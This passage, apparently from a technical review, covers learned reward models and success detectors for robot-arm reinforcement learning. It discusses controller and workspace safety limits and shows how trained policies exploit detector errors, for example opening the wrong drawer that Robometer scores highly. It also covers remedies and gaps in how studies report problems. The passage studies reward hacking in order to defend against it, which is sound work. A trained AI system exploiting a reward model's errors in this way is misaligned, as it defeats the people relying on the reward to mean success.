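The rows aren't directly comparable, because the tasks and starting policies differ. In the RoboReward trials, policies trained on a person's scores did better than those trained on the model's, succeeding 75% of the time with the toy and 90% with the drawer. In the Event2Reward trials, the same practice with Robometer gave success rates of 37.8% on the insertion tasks and 81.7% on the others. Many of these figures also come from few trials. Robometer's 85% is 17 successes in 20, which is consistent with a true rate from 62% to 97%.

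The starting policy matters too. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) had robots start from random actions on 40 tasks, mostly in simulation. With the paper's own reward model, the robots reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks. With GPT-5 as the reward model, they did so on seven, and with Robometer they learned almost nothing outside one set of simulated tasks. A reward model that can improve a partly competent policy may therefore be unable to teach a task from scratch.

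### What keeps the practice safe

None of these reward models measures safety. Protection comes from the arm's controller, limits on where the arm can go, and the people in the room.

For most tasks, HIL-SERL uses impedance control, which makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper connected its hand to a target position. The policy moves the target, and the force grows with the distance between target and hand. If the policy puts the target far inside a table, the arm presses hard against the surface. Luo and colleagues therefore cap the distance at Δ, which limits the force to

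k_p · Δ + 2 · k_d · Δ · f

Here k_p is the stiffness of the spring, k_d the strength of the damper and f the control frequency. Suppose the stiffness is 1,000 newtons per metre and the policy places the target 10 centimetres below the table surface. A cap of 1 centimetre reduces the spring's force from 100 newtons to 10. The damper can add only a limited amount. This protection doesn't cover the Jenga and pan-flipping tasks, where the policy commands forces directly.

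Workspace limits keep the hand inside a small region. For the USB task, Liu and colleagues let it move 3 centimetres to each side of its starting point, 16 centimetres down and 1 centimetre up. They also limited its rotation to about half a degree in each direction.

| Protection | Harm it can prevent | Harm it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace limits | Hitting people or equipment outside the region | Damaging the objects in the task, or a hand that reaches in |
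| Force limit and compliant control | Pressing hard against a surface for a long time | Hitting something at speed, or breaking a part that fails below the limit |
| Geometric rules | Straying from the demonstrated path, or pushing on while stuck | Hitting an object that somebody has moved since the demonstration |
| Person who takes over | Accidents that develop slowly and in plain view | Accidents that are too fast or hidden from view |
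| Stop button | Further movement after something goes wrong | The first impact, or a falling load |

A person's reaction time limits the last two protections. If an arm takes ten steps a second of up to 1 centimetre each, it can move 5 centimetres in the half-second a person needs to react, which is more than enough to hit the side of a socket. Workspace and force limits act immediately, so they protect better against fast accidents.

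Workspace and force limits also don't depend on the reward, so a mistake by the detector can't weaken them. But AutoSERL's third rule switches off the other two after a successful episode, so a false success from a learned detector could switch them off too early. This was not an issue in Liu and colleagues' trials, where people judged success.

None of these measures comes with a proof, as a shield does, that the arm will do the task safely, even in a model. The force formula bounds one part of the controller's output but doesn't guarantee that a memory card will survive that force. AutoSERL's recovery movement resembles a fallback policy, but nobody has proved that it is safe from every position the arm might reach. Schroeder and colleagues warn that their reward model doesn't replace safety mechanisms, since policies can still exploit its errors.

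### How practice amplifies the detector's mistakes

A detector can be less accurate during practice than on test images. The policy repeats whatever earns reward, including failures that the detector mistakes for success. These failures become more common, so the detector makes more mistakes even though it hasn't changed.

Suppose a robot arm's policy learns to insert a plug by copying only the attempts that a detector accepts as successful. In some failed attempts, the plug rests on the socket and looks inserted.

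| Outcome | Share of attempts before | Share the detector accepts | Share of attempts after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real success | 10% | 97% | 67% |
| Near miss | 5% | 80% | 27% |
| Other failure | 85% | 1% | 6% |

The detector classifies 95% of attempts correctly before training, but only 76% after one round, because near misses grow from 5% to 27% of attempts. Meanwhile, the real success rate rises from 10% to 67%, so anyone watching only that number would think training was going well.

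Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), who are not the HIL-SERL team, found this pattern in the experiments reported in *CriticHack*. They trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer, using Robometer as the reward. For comparison, they also trained it with the simulator's record of whether the task was complete. They then ran the policies on a physical Franka arm, with 120 trials for each kind of reward.

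| Training reward | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, physical | Wrong drawer, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

With Robometer, the arm opened both the right and the wrong drawer more often. On the physical arm, wrong-drawer failures nearly tripled and came to outnumber successes. Workspace and force limits would not prevent this, since the arm can open the wrong drawer gently and within its permitted region.

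A standard accuracy check would have missed the problem. Before training, Robometer gave a success a higher score than a failure in 85% of comparisons, which looks good. But when the failure involved the wrong drawer, the figure was only 54%, barely better than chance. Such failures made up only 17% of all failures, so they had little effect on the average:

0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85

The 0.91 is the corresponding figure for all other failures, in most of which the arm made little progress.

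The *CriticHack* team explain the effect with a standard formula for training that keeps the policy close to its starting point:

new probability of an attempt ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

Here r is the attempt's reward, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to where it started. When β is large, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all the attempts it can replace. In the drawer task, the average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for failures with the wrong drawer and 0.32 overall, so both outcomes became more common. If β is small and the highest-scoring attempts are failures, training can make success less common.

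The drawer policies were trained in simulation, so this experiment doesn't show the effect developing during physical practice. Liang and colleagues saw a related problem when they used RoboReward to train a physical arm. RoboReward often gave the maximum reward for picking up the wrong object, which reinforced the mistake.

Schroeder and colleagues compared reward models' estimates of robots' progress with the robots' actual progress. General-purpose models such as GPT-5 erred mainly by giving high estimates when the robot had not done the task. The models missed brief events, misjudged partly visible objects, and gave credit when an object was only close to its goal.

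### Remedies and their limits

The most common remedy is to train the detector on failures that look like success. For *PAKT* (2026), a person recorded about 1,500 images of success and 3,000 of failure for each task. The failures deliberately included half-inserted parts and parts in the wrong slot. Lee and colleagues had few failure videos, so they made some by pairing a successful video with a different instruction or by cutting it short. Without these examples, their smaller model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points. Schroeder and colleagues found that robots exploited their model much more often when its training videos showed only expert behaviour.

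Training a reward model on examples of failure helps mainly with mistakes that somebody has anticipated. Robometer's training data included failures and videos paired with the wrong instruction, yet the model still gave high scores for opening the wrong drawer.

A more accurate reward model does usually help the arm learn. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, reward models with smaller errors led to higher success rates, with a correlation of 0.83. This is compatible with the drawer results, because a model can be accurate enough to raise the success rate and still reward one kind of failure. An engineer should therefore measure accuracy separately for the failures that matter most.

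A detector can have high overall accuracy and still be biased towards false successes. The detector in *GroundedDream* (2026) judged 468 of 500 simulated attempts correctly, but it accepted 24 of 224 failures (11%) while missing only 8 of 276 successes (3%). The test set for each task on a physical robot had 15 attempts, so even a perfect result would be consistent with an error rate of up to 18%.

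*CriticHack* proposes a check before training. An engineer runs the starting policy, labels each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another kind of failure, and compares the average rewards. If wrong-object failures receive a higher average reward than the attempts they can replace, training is likely to make them more common. The check needed 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. It predicted the outcome correctly in all nine studies, and in seven of them the prediction was made before training. However, the engineer has to know which kind of failure to look for.

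They also tested a way to correct the reward. After each simulated attempt, a program returns every object that the instruction doesn't mention to its original place, renders the images again and has Robometer score them, so the arm gets no credit for opening the wrong drawer. On the physical arm, this reduced wrong-drawer failures from 24.2% to 10.8%, with about the same success rate. In a simulated stacking task, ordinary Robometer training had raised wrong-object failures from 20% to 69%, and the corrected reward eliminated them. These results are strong evidence for the correction, but it works only when the arm is trained in a simulator. Keeping the policy closer to its starting point only slowed the problem.

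An arm that practises on hardware could have its detector retrained on the detector's new mistakes. The detectors in *PAKT* and *Event2Reward* stay fixed during practice, so they can't learn from the images they misclassify. Retraining would also require somebody to find the false successes, meaning failures that the detector marked as successes. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) tried to find them in simulation using the robot's joint measurements, but the method relied on speed differences of about one part in a thousand, which real sensors would not pick up.

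### What the studies leave out

These studies usually report success rates and training times but give little detail about what went wrong during practice. The HIL-SERL paper reports that training did not damage the delicate computer parts and that the assembled computer started, but it gives no counts of collisions, dropped objects or near misses. Liu and colleagues don't give any either, although they present safety as one reason for their rules.

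The HIL-SERL paper also doesn't report the number of resets, but its other numbers imply a minimum. The timing-belt policy trained on 108,000 steps, with at most 200 steps per attempt, so it took at least 540 attempts. A person reset the task for each one. The memory-card task took at least 320 attempts, with automatic resets.

Several papers report the share of steps under human control, which measures the person's workload but not the danger. Ten steps spent nudging the arm to speed up learning count the same as ten steps spent preventing a collision. A falling share may mean that the arm has become safer, or only that it needs less help with the task.

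*Practice Is Not Free* (Telrandhe and Sharma, 2026) shows what a fuller record could look like. A low-cost arm moved a cube into a tray and back while a program logged the time, joint movement and human help for each attempt. The policies were fixed and the detector was hand-written, so the study tested the record-keeping rather than learning. The detector still needed three corrections before it was reliable. One required the cube to stay still for 15 frames, because a cube in mid-air could look as if it were in the tray.

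In 51 minutes of robot time, failures took up 27% of the execution time under a simple rule of continuing to try, and 36% under a rule of asking for help after two failures in a row. The difference could be due to chance, since there were only five sessions. In the log, most of the extra human time under the second rule came from cubes that the arm had knocked out of reach, which a success rate would not show. But the log doesn't record near misses, so an attempt in which the arm stops a centimetre from somebody's hand and nobody steps in looks like any other.
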